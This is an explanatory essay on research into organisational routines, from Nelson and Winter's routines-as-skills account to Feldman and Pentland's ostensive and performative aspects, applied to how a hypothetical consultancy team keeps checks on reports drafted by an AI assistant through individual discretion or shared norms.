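# Shared norms or individual judgement: what research on organisational routines predicts about how teams govern their use of AI

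## What does it mean for a safeguard on AI use to rest on individual discretion or on a shared norm?

Organisational routines are the repeated patterns of action that groups use to get regular work done, such as how a hospital ward hands over its patients at the end of a shift. Economists and organisation scholars have studied them for decades, partly to explain why organisations keep doing things the same way after the people, and sometimes the reasons, have changed. Two accounts have been especially influential. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as something like a firm's skills. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland later distinguished people's idea of a routine from how they perform it on a given day.

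Teams now use AI assistants to draft, analyse and write code, and they need ways to keep the assistant's work in line with what they owe their clients and anyone else the work affects. A safeguard is any practice with that purpose, such as checking a draft against its sources or keeping a client's payroll file out of the chat window. Some safeguards work only when the person using the assistant chooses to apply them, while others rest on what the whole team expects. Existing research on routines offers a way to predict which safeguards will last.

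### What an assistant does in a team

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains, and in line with the user's expectations. An assistant can follow an instruction and still fail the last condition if it does so in a way the user would find surprising, which is why Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to check in before unexpected steps. They mostly discuss assistants with a single user, but they allow for "semi-personal" ones that serve a small, defined group, such as the employees of a small business.

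Within a team, AI can do much more than drafting. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, describe an assistant that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It had its own account in the teams' chats, documents and code repositories. People could ask it to summarise a thread they had missed or to file a bug. It could also act without a request, such as by scheduling a meeting when the chat implied that the team needed one.

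In a hypothetical consultancy team of eight, an AI assistant drafts each client report from notes and data that the responsible author supplies. The drafts read well and are mostly right. Each contains perhaps forty factual claims, such as market sizes, dates and competitors' prices, and now and then one is wrong in a way that nobody could spot from the prose. The team's safeguard is that someone checks every factual claim before the report goes out.

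### Alignment at the point of use

Value alignment usually refers to a problem for developers, who must make an AI system act on appropriate values and choose those values when people disagree. Developers settle much of this before a team starts using the assistant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which are best guesses at the right behaviour when nobody has stated a preference. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, sorts control into three levels. Vendors set alignment in training, organisations configure prompts and workflows, and users write queries and judge the answers. An organisation that buys a commercial assistant can act at the second and third levels but cannot relax the constraints the vendor set in training.

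Park also works out how tightly that first level can bind. Suppose a model, asked in neutral terms, recommends option B with probability p₀, where p₀ is at least one half. Let κ be the furthest that prompts and context can pull its recommendations from this starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Tipping the model towards option A then requires

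κ ≥ ½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀)).

The threshold is about 0.51 when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99, and 2.76 when it is 0.999, so the stronger the default, the less a better prompt can change it. Nobody outside the vendor can determine κ for a commercial system. But when Park compared an open-weight model before and after alignment training, the trained version was much less able to shift its recommendation, even when the context legitimately called for it.

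So the consultants cannot solve every problem by configuring the assistant, and they cannot count on it to have the relevant information about their situation. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about what will happen to its output downstream or what safeguards exist outside it. The assistant that drafts the report cannot determine whether a colleague will check the figures, or whether the client will sign a lease based on them.

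In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and the context (users, task and oversight). They give the example of two clinical systems that receive a question about a drug interaction. One returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before answering. Because both systems run the same model, testing the model alone could not distinguish them. They also audited 16 alignment benchmarks and found none that scored whether a model's output helps the user check it, which is the property the eight consultants most depend on.

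Gabriel and colleagues treat alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party to another's detriment, or when it harms the user or society and benefits nobody. A false market figure in a client report could qualify in either way. If the assistant invents the figure, nobody gains and the case is a plain malfunction. If the report's author lets it through because checking would have taken an afternoon, the arrangement has served the user to the client's detriment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should answer to normative standards suited to its social role, which the stakeholders negotiate, and not to one user's preferences. On that view too, the author's wish to avoid the check would not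 settle what the team owes the client.

The four-party account has no separate place for the team. The consultant who writes a report is a user and the client is part of society, but the other seven consultants, whose reputation is also affected by each report, fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* comes a little closer to including the team. It lists operators, who build on Anthropic's interface, alongside Anthropic and end users as "principals" whose interests the model has to weigh. An employer can be an operator, but eight people who subscribe to a finished product are probably just eight end users.

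Whatever the developer has decided, team members still choose what to delegate, which data to enter, what to check, what to disclose to the recipient and when to stop the assistant. These choices can undermine a well-designed tool. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, argue that even "normatively perfect artifacts" do not guarantee a system that behaves well. They cite a child welfare service that introduced a more accurate tool for flagging high-risk cases, which caseworkers overrode more often than was justified. Discretion made a good tool less effective in this case, but the same readiness to overrule a worse tool might have protected children. Value alignment at the point of use covers both the assistant's behaviour and these human decisions, and depends on whether each piece of work done with the assistant gives the people it affects what the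 team owes them.

### Two kinds of safeguard

An individual-discretion safeguard operates only if the person using the assistant decides to apply it. A shared-norm safeguard is one that team members expect one another to apply, and others notice when someone omits it. This report coined both terms, and they are not established in the literature on routines or on AI.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, author of *Norms in the Wild*, defines a norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations about others in their group. Empirical expectations concern what the others actually do, and normative expectations concern what they think one ought to do. A consultant who checks claims because the other seven check theirs and would think less of anyone who didn't is following a norm. The same consultant may well stop after learning that the others have stopped. Punishment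 often accompanies norms, but Bicchieri's definition does not require it.

Expectations about how co-workers should use AI are already easy to find. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft and asked, in an open question, what counts as good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. The minimum for 630 respondents (63.6%, which implies about 990 answers) was to read and verify the work before sending it. Respondents agreed far less about disclosure. While 118 wanted senders to state that they had used AI and how much it had contributed, 50 rejected any special duty to disclose or reversed the obligation.

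These statements come from one company and describe what colleagues ought to do, so they don't show how often anyone does it. The two kinds of expectation can diverge. One respondent agreed that attribution was good practice, but described a workplace where everyone visibly dumped their work into the AI tool, and admitted doing the same because management had told them to. The normative expectation remained, but very little behaviour supported it.

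A shared norm does not necessarily favour care, and it is a safeguard only if team members expect one another to take the protective step. The product managers in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) reported that team norms consistently influenced what they delegated. Some of those norms encouraged experiment, while others protected older ways of working. In *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026), a study of user-experience designers and the people they work with, participants each judged the usefulness of AI by their own priorities. Some had colleagues who relied on unverified output and even boasted of results that were entirely AI-generated. People seldom boast of something they expect their audience to condemn, so at least some of those teams may have had a norm that favoured careless use.

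Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that teams agree who checks what and what counts as adequate review, instead of "relying on individual conscientiousness". This is close to recommending that safeguards rest on a shared norm rather than on individual discretion. They offer it as an implication of their survey and did not test it.

### Habit, norm, rule, routine and restriction

An organisation that has one of these five things can easily believe it has another.

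| Term | What it is | Example with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal habit | Something one person does regularly, without deciding afresh each time | One analyst always opens every source the assistant cites |
| Norm | Something members of a group expect of one another | Colleagues expect a note saying which parts of a document the assistant wrote |
| Written rule | An instruction in a policy, checklist or contract | The staff handbook forbids pasting client data into the assistant |
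| Routine | A repeated, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions by several people | One person drafts with the assistant, a second traces the claims, a third releases the report |
| Software restriction | A setting that blocks or forces an action whatever the user intends | The assistant cannot open folders that an administrator has not shared with it |

Habits and routines are the two concepts most often confused. If eight authors each check their own reports in private, the team has eight habits, even if they all check in the same way. A routine requires one person's step to depend on another's. A norm can exist without a routine, as when everyone expects disclosure but each person discloses differently. A team can also have a routine without a norm, as when it follows the same steps every week but nobody minds much if one is skipped.

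Written rules and software restrictions are both artefacts, meaning physical or digital objects that record or shape what people do. A locked folder stays locked even if someone forgets the rule, while a handbook page has no effect unless someone remembers to follow it. In the deployment that Qadri and colleagues describe, an administrator set which folders the assistant could read by default, and teams could keep a list of the people it was allowed to message privately. Those settings held whether or not anyone was thinking about them. Some software features fall between written rules and software restrictions. For example, teams could add the tag #NoAgent to a message or document to stop the assistant from reading it. The software enforces the tag, but a person has to remember to type it, so the safeguard rests partly on individual discretion.

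### One check, two versions

In the first version of their safeguard, the eight consultants leave the check to each report's author. One opens every source, another verifies the numbers and trusts the rest, and a third is careful only in quiet weeks. Checked and unchecked claims read alike, so nobody else in the team knows how each report was checked until a client complains.

In the second version, all eight expect one another to do the check. Whoever checks the report writes the source beside each claim, and whoever releases it looks for those notes. When a draft arrives without them on a busy Thursday, a colleague asks where they are.

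A shared norm does not require a manager or a penalty, and the author can still do the checking. But the check must leave some visible trace, because otherwise colleagues could not notice when it was skipped. A shared norm also leaves room for judgement. In the Microsoft survey, 87 respondents raised the question of who should check AI output and how thoroughly, and some wanted more scrutiny when the stakes were higher. The consultants can hold one another to checking every claim and still let each author decide whether a trade magazine is good enough support for a market estimate.

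The team's handbook could tell authors to check every factual claim before a report goes to a client, and this rule would fit both versions. In the first, the authors have read the rule, agree with it and apply it as they see fit. In the second, it records what they would expect of one another anyway. An auditor who asked only whether the team had a policy would get the same answer in both cases. Asking what happened the last time somebody skipped the check would be more informative. Under the first version, usually nothing happened, because nobody knew the check had been skipped.

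A safeguard that rests on individual discretion is not necessarily worse on any given day. Eight scrupulous authors working alone may let fewer errors through than a team whose members fill in the source notes without opening the sources. It is harder to compare the two on durability, which is how far a safeguard keeps operating and serving its purpose as people, tools and workload change. Suppose the most careful author takes another job, and the assistant improves until two hundred claims in a row are correct and checking begins to feel like a waste of time. Suppose also that by then the others had adopted that author's habit of checking, so that all eight did it routinely before sending a report. Would the habit survive the author's departure, and would the team still catch an error when one came? Can routine make a safeguard last when it began as one person's judgement?

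## How did Nelson and Winter explain why firms keep acting as they do?

If a careful author's habit of checking reports continues after the author leaves the team, something besides that person's judgement must be keeping it going. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter asked what keeps whole firms acting as they do. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), they proposed that firms mostly carry on with the routines they already have, and that most of the apparent choosing happens automatically inside those routines. They were arguing against economics textbooks in which a firm does whatever earns it the most, given the methods open to it, and repeats last year's choice only if that choice is still the best one.

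Nelson and Winter drew on work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert studied how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions in organisations. March and Simon (1958) described performance programmes, which Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, summarise as fixed, learned responses to a defined stimulus. Someone with such a programme no longer has to search for options. Cyert and March (1963) gave a similar role to standard operating procedures, such as rules for performing a task or keeping records. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the Carnegie researchers found large firms setting prices and output by these procedures and by local problem-solving, without calculating the best option each time. But the Carnegie researchers had concentrated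 on the inside of the firm, and Winter wanted to know what would happen when many such firms competed in an industry.

### Routines as the skills of a firm

Nelson and Winter begin with individual skill, which their chapter "Skills" defines as an ability to carry out a coordinated series of actions smoothly and, in familiar conditions, successfully. Serving at tennis is a skill, and so is judging which candidate to hire. Each step triggers the next, which is why a typist who types "through" without thinking has to slow down for "hguorht". Skilled people also make many choices without noticing them. For example, a driver who sets out for the hardware shop on a Saturday can end up on the motorway slip road to work.

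Much of the knowledge behind a skill is tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Swimmers stay afloat partly because they avoid emptying their lungs when they breathe out, but few know they do this. Some skills, like the tennis serve, happen too fast for anyone to give instructions during them. Performers also rely on conditions they have never had reason to notice, and a description that covers every detail tends to lose the connections between the details. Still, Nelson and Winter treat tacitness as a matter of degree and of the effort needed to put the knowledge into words. People can explain a great deal when enough depends on it. In a few emergencies, people on the ground have talked someone with no pilot's training through landing a small plane.

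Skilled people act quickly because they don't stop to deliberate, but this means they may do the wrong thing skilfully. An American driving in London for the first time still has fast reflexes, but they respond to the wrong cues.

Nelson and Winter then extend this to organisations, writing that "Routines are the skills of an organization." A routine runs without the attention of top management, much as a skill runs without conscious attention. Relying on routines has a greater drawback than relying on skills, because an organisation has nothing like a brain that can take over and improvise. It may not respond at all if it lacks the right routine, whereas a person without the right skill will still respond, though awkwardly.

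Nelson and Winter mainly had in mind large, complex organisations that provide visibly the same thing for years, such as hand tools or lessons for seven-year-olds. Consulting firms, they wrote, "do not fit neatly into the routine operation mold." The eight consultants in the previous section therefore fall outside their main subject because of both the team's size and its trade. But checking claims may be the most repetitive thing those consultants do, and Nelson and Winter extended the word "routine" to cover regular ways of tackling new problems. It seems fair to apply their reasoning to a small team, but only to the extent that its work repeats.

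### Routines as memory

Nelson and Winter argue that organisations "remember by doing". A firm that makes computers retains the knowledge of how to make them by making them. Each member remembers one job, including the signals that call for it. On an assembly line, the signal is the arrival of a half-built car. A worker's gesture of "down a little more" to a crane operator works only if the operator can read it. Most of the knowledge is therefore in individual heads, but it works only in combination, and people have fitted their parts together through shared experience. Nobody needs to understand the whole. So much of the knowledge is tacit that no manual could contain it, though written plans can help people work out why a routine has broken down.

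Firms keep this kind of memory by using it. A lathe operator who makes the same few parts every week stays good at them without trying, but gradually loses the skill of making parts that the firm dropped three years ago. Skills that people use only briefly every year or two deteriorate, and one person's lapse can put colleagues in a situation for which they have no routine. A firm can hold drills, but these cost money and are never quite as good as real use. By this reasoning, a team should find it much easier to keep up an everyday check than to stay ready for the serious failure that the check almost never finds.

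Departures also threaten routines. Many do little harm, because a supervisor already knows everything the leaver knew or the firm can hire someone who does. But sometimes only the leaver knew something important, such as what to do when a particular machine starts to vibrate too much. The successor has to work it out from whatever clues the leaver left and from the advice of people in neighbouring jobs, who may redefine the vacant role in their own interest. Nelson and Winter conclude that in such cases the routine "will mutate".

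If the firm knows in advance that someone is leaving, that person can train a successor. How well this works depends on how much of the knowledge is tacit, whether the training period resembles the full job, and whether the leaver wants the successor to learn. Firms also defend their routines by choosing recruits who suit the existing way of working, training them in it and watching for deviations. These defences block some improvements too, partly because a change that seems obviously good to one employee can cause trouble for another.

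Nelson and Winter suspect that slow changes do the most damage in the long run. If pay falls a little behind the market, for example, a firm may gradually lose its better and more motivated staff. The quality of its product then declines too slowly for anyone to connect it with pay.

### A card game as a test

In the 1980s psychologists identified procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is relatively automatic and hard to put into words. Cohen and Bacdayan's *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994) used a laboratory experiment to test whether people remember their parts of a shared routine this way.

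Their subjects played a card game in pairs. Egidi (1995) repeated the experiment with a large number of pairs, and explains in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* that each player had to discover intermediate goals and fit each move to the partner's. A computer recorded what they did. In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo later used a version in which the players were not allowed to talk. The game has two main strategies, and which one works better depends on how the cards are dealt, so a pair that always plays the same way will do well on some deals and waste moves on others.

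Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs of players developed interlocking patterns of play with the main features of an organisational routine. Practice made the pairs faster, but Winter stresses that their speed depended on the form in which they met the problem. Fully rational players would treat two versions of a problem with the same logical structure alike, but these players did not. Felin and Foss (2004), in *Organizational Routines*, describe the same result as sluggish adjustment when the game's specification changed. Cohen and Bacdayan warn that routines can seriously hurt performance when people automatically transfer them to situations where they don't belong.

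Winter finds this compelling support for the claim in the paper's title, while Felin and Foss think its implications for firms are unclear. The experiment supports one important link in Nelson and Winter's argument, since it suggests that two people can hold a joint routine as a matched pair of personal skills. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because partners in a card game want the same result and so have no reason to shirk, hide what they know or resent a change in how they play, while people in firms often have such reasons.

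### Routines as truces

An employee who knows what to do may still prefer not to do it. Nelson and Winter think employers have to leave their staff a good deal of discretion, except in simple jobs that a supervisor can easily watch. People with this discretion may work well because the firm measures their output, because they hope for promotion, or because the people around them take the job seriously.

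What people in a firm do can differ a lot from what its rules require. In an office that officially works from nine to five, very little may get done before 9:30 or after 4:45, and everyone plans accordingly. Nelson and Winter still count this as routine operation. They later wrote with Becker and Lazaric, in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), that a routine consists of the actual patterns of behaviour, "not the managerially desired patterns". If everyone expects a rule to go unenforced, ignoring it can be part of the routine.

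Nelson and Winter call the resulting settlement a truce. People work to their usual standard and complain about as much as usual, and nobody pushes for a major change in the terms. In a shop, for example, some assistants might ignore customers if the manager never looked in. The manager looks in now and then, and the assistants do about as much work as that supervision requires, though nobody has explicitly agreed to this arrangement.

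Because its terms are mostly unspoken, a truce makes people cautious. They learn from past disputes what to expect of one another, and they watch for signs that somebody wants to reopen a dispute. Someone with a sensible idea may drop it because colleagues would take it as a provocation. Others may reject a harmless suggestion in case it is a test of whether they will defend their position. Nelson and Winter regard the fear of breaking the truce as one of the strongest forces keeping organisations doing what they already do.

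A truce, like a shared norm, does not necessarily favour careful work. If colleagues have come to approve one another's reports without checking them, that arrangement is as hard to change as a practice of checking would be, and a consultant who began asking for sources would be breaking the truce.

A truce can end when the firm starts to lose money, because the old routine no longer pays for itself and the truce depends on a workable routine. Nelson and Winter cite a 1981 book by Philip Nelson on firms in serious trouble, where members' conflicting interests did much to prevent the organisation from coping. New people can also unsettle the terms of a truce. A firm that opens a second plant can copy the machines and job descriptions, but its personnel department is unlikely to find recruits who will get along on the same terms as the people in the first plant. Even a few members who suddenly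 return to the official rules can disrupt work that everyone else has organised around the unofficial ones.

Winter cites Zbaracki and Bergen's 2010 study of a pricing routine as an example of later research that made fruitful use of the idea of a truce. He also concedes that the idea's main limitation is that it helps to explain why routines persist and why changing them causes so much trouble, but gives little indication of which way they will change.

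### Routines as genes

The comparison with genes shifts attention from one firm to a whole industry. Routines differ between firms and persist within them, and they affect which firms make money. A firm with a profitable routine can grow and use it on a larger scale, while competitors try to imitate it. Over time, more of the industry's work follows that routine, even if no firm has changed its routines.

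Nelson and Winter questioned economists' usual assumption that copying is easy, so that a firm with two identical plants would produce exactly twice as much as a firm with one. They cite Polanyi, who saw a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany.

A firm that copies its own routine has a working original to learn from. It can move some experienced people to the new plant or let newcomers learn beside them, and even a few experienced people can save the others much of the effort of learning. Some employees may not cooperate, for instance because they don't want anyone to find out how easy their job is or which shortcuts they take. A competitor usually cannot see inside the original plant, so it can try to hire people away but has to work out the rest for itself.

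A routine persists in an industry when other firms copy it or the firms using it grow, and it dies out when those firms lose money. Once sales no longer cover costs, a firm will typically look for a new routine. If it keeps the old one, it may have to shrink when it cannot afford to replace a large machine, and after several such reductions the firm and its routine may disappear. Because this selection works through profit, it would preserve a safeguard only if going without it reduced the firm's profit. Nelson and Winter mention that when quality control fails, customers may receive an inferior product and, with luck, not notice. If they don't notice, the firm has little financial reason to improve.

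Routines can also change from within. In one of Nelson and Winter's examples, a repairer who comes to fix a machine tells the foreman that this fault has become common since the supplier switched to aluminium parts. A routine repair call could thus lead the firm to run the machine differently or to buy another kind. So Nelson and Winter present the claim that firms will go on using their past routines only as a "first approximation".

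### Where are the individuals?

Felin and Foss object that this theory attributes to organisations things that only people can do. They think social scientists should explain what a group does by the actions and interactions of its members, a principle known as methodological individualism. They complain that Nelson and Winter use a metaphor to get from individual skills to organisational routines, without showing how one produces the other. As a result, they argue, researchers still could not say where routines come from or agree on how to measure them. They also suspect that some effects attributed to routines are really due to who works where. If the most promising scientists choose to join the best laboratories, the success of those laboratories may owe more to the scientists than to anything the laboratories do.

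Foss (2006) goes further in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, arguing that an evolutionary theory needs firms that adjust slowly, but that slowness can have other causes, such as managers' biases or political deadlock between factions. Deadlock is a strange example to use against Nelson and Winter, who had already included it in their account by describing routines as truces. But the example does lend weight to another of Felin and Foss's complaints, that researchers use the word "routine" so broadly that it comes to mean nearly everything about an organisation.

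In the comments below Foss's post, his co-author Peter Klein asked what evidence could settle the matter. One could replace a firm's entire workforce and see whether it behaved as before, but if routines exist only in the people who perform them, this would remove the routines too and show nothing. Another commenter, Brayden King, brought up McDonald's, where staff turnover is high but the product stays the same, down to the amount of ketchup on the bun.

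McDonald's does not lose all its staff on one day, so there is nearly always someone left to show newcomers what to do. On Nelson and Winter's account, a routine should usually survive if people leave a few at a time, provided none of them was the only one who knew something vital. It should largely collapse if everybody leaves at once, even if the manuals and equipment remain. If behaviour depended only on individuals' traits, the pace of replacement would matter much less, and the outcome would depend on how closely the new people resembled the old. Detailed manuals and well-designed equipment, which McDonald's presumably has, could reduce the difference between gradual and sudden turnover.

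Winter replies that he and Nelson did provide a foundation in individual behaviour, in their chapter on skills. The people it describes act largely from habit and experience, unlike the calculating individuals of standard economics. Winter argues that psychology has since moved towards this view, citing work on procedural memory and Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Cohen (2012) similarly traces what is distinctive about routines to the psychology of individual habit. Winter admits that nobody has adequately explained how people's separate skills combine into a complex organisational capability. But he thinks the behaviour of large organisations is less well understood than that of individuals, and that research should give it priority.

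Nelson and Winter did consider individuals, though critics say they left them out. They held that most of a firm's knowledge is in its members' memories, and much of their chapter on organisations is about people who shirk, protect their positions or decline to train a successor. The criticism that they said too little about where routines come from is harder to dismiss. Felin and Foss quote Winter himself as saying that this question "deserves vastly more attention".

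Critics also say that researchers in this tradition treat routines as black boxes, naming and counting them without looking inside. Feldman and colleagues direct this criticism at later researchers of firms' capabilities, who assumed that people carry out routines as designed. Nelson and Winter did not assume this, but they also did not observe particular people performing a routine, as Feldman and Pentland later would. By 2005 they were moving in that direction. In their joint paper with Becker and colleagues, they describe routines that often take effort to accomplish and that the people performing them can almost always amend. Those people may help to keep a routine stable as long as it serves their interests, gives them status or makes sense to them.

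## What did Feldman and Pentland change in that account?

Nelson and Winter expected firms mostly to carry on as before, and Martha Feldman at first expected much the same. She studied the student housing department of a large American state university to learn what kept routines stable, but found that most of the routines she had chosen were changing substantially. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) traced much of this change to the people who performed the routines, who changed what they did in response to how things had gone last time. She and Brian Pentland then built a theory in which a routine is partly an idea and partly what people do, and each can change the other.

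### Routines chosen for their stability

Members of the department identified five routines for Feldman: budgeting for the buildings, hiring student staff, training them, moving students into the halls, and closing the halls at the end of the year. All five happened every year and involved many people, so she thought they would be especially unlikely to change. Over four years she spent about 1,750 hours in the department, attending meetings, shadowing staff and eventually taking part in some of the work.

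The simplest change concerned damaged rooms. Staff often inspected the rooms after the students had left, and the parents paid for any damage. The building directors, who each usually ran one hall, thought part of their job was to teach students to live away from home, and they were unhappy that the parents paid so easily. A director might deal only with a father's secretary, while the student who had broken a mirror never had to answer for it. One director devised an inventory for residents and staff to fill in at the start of the year and go over together before the residents moved out. Other directors began to adopt it in the second year of Feldman's study, and all of them were using it by the end.

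The routine for moving students into the halls changed nearly every year. Ten thousand students used to arrive at a dozen halls over a three-day weekend, and each hall managed the move in its own way. Traffic jams were long and parents were angry. A central administrator took charge and arranged with the city police to make the streets outside the halls one-way, and families got thirty minutes to unload. Staff then found another site for the carpet sellers who were blocking the entrances. One year the athletic department scheduled a home football game for the usual first day of the move, so the housing staff had to change the dates.

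In Feldman's terms, people respond to such results by repairing, expanding or striving. They repair a routine when it fails to produce the result they intended, or produces one they don't want, as when the football game threatened to disrupt the move. They expand it when a result gives them a new opportunity. They strive when a routine falls short of an ideal, even if it does what they intended. The damage inventory was both a repair and a case of striving. It corrected an arrangement that had turned directors into bill collectors, and it brought the job closer to what the directors thought it should be.

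A repair may only return the routine to a stable state. Expanding and striving are more likely to lead to further change, because each success can raise the standard for the next attempt. For example, moving the carpet sellers would have made little sense while the streets were still jammed.

Feldman's choice of setting probably made change more likely. She avoided more standardised work because she wanted to study people with discretion, and the staff were strongly committed to the students' welfare. A yearly routine also leaves months to think about what went wrong. A team that checks a report every few days has less time to reflect between checks but many more chances to depart from the pattern.

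### The routine in principle and the routine in practice

Feldman borrowed the words "ostensive" and "performative" from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who contrasted two ways of defining society. An ostensive definition treats society as something that exists in principle and that an outside observer can describe, while a performative definition treats it as something people bring about through what they do. In 2000 Feldman still used the words for two different pictures of a routine. She wrote that an ostensive routine might involve no active thinking, but that the routines people carried out always involved thought and feeling.

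In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), Feldman and Pentland treated the two pictures as two aspects of every routine. The ostensive aspect is the routine in principle, the general pattern people have in mind. The performative aspect is the routine in practice, the specific actions of specific people at specific times and places. For the eight consultants, the ostensive aspect is their idea of how the team checks a report, and the performative aspect includes what one of them did with last Thursday's draft.

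A routine's ostensive and performative aspects depend on each other. People need the idea of the routine to recognise or name a pattern in what they do, and without performances there would be no pattern to recognise. In their later handbook chapter, Feldman and colleagues compare the ostensive aspect to the everyday idea of blue, which people learn from blue things that someone can point to.

Feldman and Pentland argue that people use the ostensive aspect to guide performances, to account for them and to refer to them. Performances in turn create, maintain and modify the ostensive aspect. Matsubayashi (2025) explains how performances do this in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*. Repeated actions become a routine only when people recognise a pattern in them. If people stop performing the routine, the pattern eventually disappears. People may also depart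 from the pattern because circumstances have changed or because they have reflected on their work, and if they keep the departure, it becomes part of the pattern.

Nelson and Winter had already made some of this argument, holding that organisations remember by doing and that routines can change from within. But they focused mostly on what keeps a routine going, and often explained change by people leaving, a breakdown or a loss of profit. Feldman and Pentland also treat ordinary performance as a source of change, so in their account a routine can change while the same people keep doing the same job successfully.

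### One full cycle of hiring

Feldman described the department's hiring routine before she and Pentland had settled on these definitions, but her case fits them well. The department hired about 350 students a year to live and work in the halls. Anyone there could say "now we are doing hiring" and colleagues would know roughly what rules and actions this implied. The speaker was using the ostensive aspect to refer to a large set of activities. The ostensive aspect also guided staff, who knew to collect applications, screen and interview applicants, and then make offers or send rejections. Each hall did this separately, so one applicant could receive several offers.

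People also used their idea of hiring to account for particular choices. Early in the study, the staff of one hall discussed an applicant with a reputation for partying. They expected him to keep partying if they hired him, which would be a problem, but some argued that he would relate well to residents the other staff didn't relate to. They hired him. The decision made sense to people who thought hiring was meant to produce a team as varied as the residents, though it might have looked careless to an outsider.

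Nearly everyone agreed that hiring separately wasted time, and a central administrator redesigned the process. Applicants now attended an information meeting, listed three halls in order of preference and took two classes, during which current staff evaluated them in group exercises. Those who scored high enough went on to interviews in the halls. The building directors then met to compare their choices, and each successful applicant received a single offer. The redesign began as a plan, and the staff created a new pattern by carrying it out and maintained that pattern by repeating it.

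The new screening produced staff of more uniform quality, which the building directors had not intended. The central administrators saw this as an opportunity to expand, and trained staff as specialists in problems such as alcohol abuse and eating disorders. This required people who could all absorb and pass on expert information. The directors still wanted teams whose members differed from one another, so the department now had at least two ideas of what good hiring was. The directors began to bypass the official process. If they kept doing so, people would come to expect it, and the ostensive aspect would change again.

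The specialists changed what building directors heard about, as well as the training. Before the department had specialists, a director who learned that a resident might have bulimia gave the staff information and helped them support the other residents. In a later case, a staff member went to the eating-disorder specialist, and the director found out only when the resident would not move out at the end of the year. Neither approach had any visible effect on the resident's illness, but the second director had lost the chance to help the other residents, some of whom had become hostile. Directors stopped hearing about such problems because staff now had someone else to ask, although nobody seems to have decided that this should happen.

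Throughout these changes, the outline of hiring stayed the same. People applied, staff screened and interviewed them, and some received offers. Anyone who compared only the outlines from the first and last years would have missed nearly everything that changed.

### Accounts of the work and the work itself

If a routine has two aspects, people's descriptions of it may differ from what they do. A worker asked about variety may think of how much customers' requests differ, while an observer would record the order in which the worker does things. Work that people describe as uniform could therefore vary in practice, and work they describe as varied could be uniform. Even if all eight consultants sincerely say that they check reports in the same way, they may do it in eight different ways.

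*The (N)Ever-Changing World* tested two theories of how varied routines are in practice, using work that included processing invoices. One theory predicts a few stable patterns of action, with odd ones appearing mainly when an unusual case comes in. The other predicts many patterns, which change over time and owe little to unusual cases. The researchers represented the work as a network of actions and fitted a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of the next action depends only on the current one:

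pᵢⱼ = P(next action is j | current action is i).

If the routine is stationary, these probabilities stay the same over time, but here they did not. Over five months the routines generated hundreds of different patterns, and these changed significantly although apparently nobody outside had intervened. Atypical patterns were associated with the experience of the people doing the work, but not with large invoices from unusual vendors.

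This result makes it harder to dismiss Feldman's findings as specific to committed staff with wide discretion. But her housing staff changed their routines to improve them, whereas the changes in the invoice study did not seem to reflect learning or improved performance. Similarly, a team's check could gain or lose steps over a few months without anyone trying to improve or weaken it.

Variation is not always careless, however. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Routines as Things*, cite a study of how doctors hand over patients in intensive care. By giving information out of the usual order, a doctor can signal that a problem needs a longer conversation. An auditor who counted only departures from the standard order would record this as a lapse, though it may protect the patient better.

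### Why a handbook is not a routine

Many researchers after 2003 looked for the ostensive aspect in written procedures, which Pentland and Feldman object to in their 2005 paper on routines as a unit of analysis. In Matsubayashi's summary, their example is a poster in a car dealership with the slogan that the customer is always right. A mechanic laughs at it and explains that the managers put it up. The poster is an artefact, while the mechanic's own understanding of how the dealership treats customers belongs to the ostensive aspect.

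Pentland and Feldman (2008), in *Designing routines*, use a failed software implementation to show what can go wrong when people confuse artefacts with patterns of action. In the paper's subtitle, they call it folly to design the artefacts while hoping for the patterns. They argue that assumptions centred on artefacts are a poor basis for designing a routine, because a routine is a generative system, in which the interdependent actions of several people produce a recognisable pattern. Even when the software is finished, that pattern forms only once people act, and they may not act as the designer imagined.

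The consultants might try to make sure their check is done by adding a box for sources to the report template. Everyone would see the box, and the software could even block the release of a report while it was empty. But an author could still fill the box by copying a reference from the assistant's draft without opening the source.

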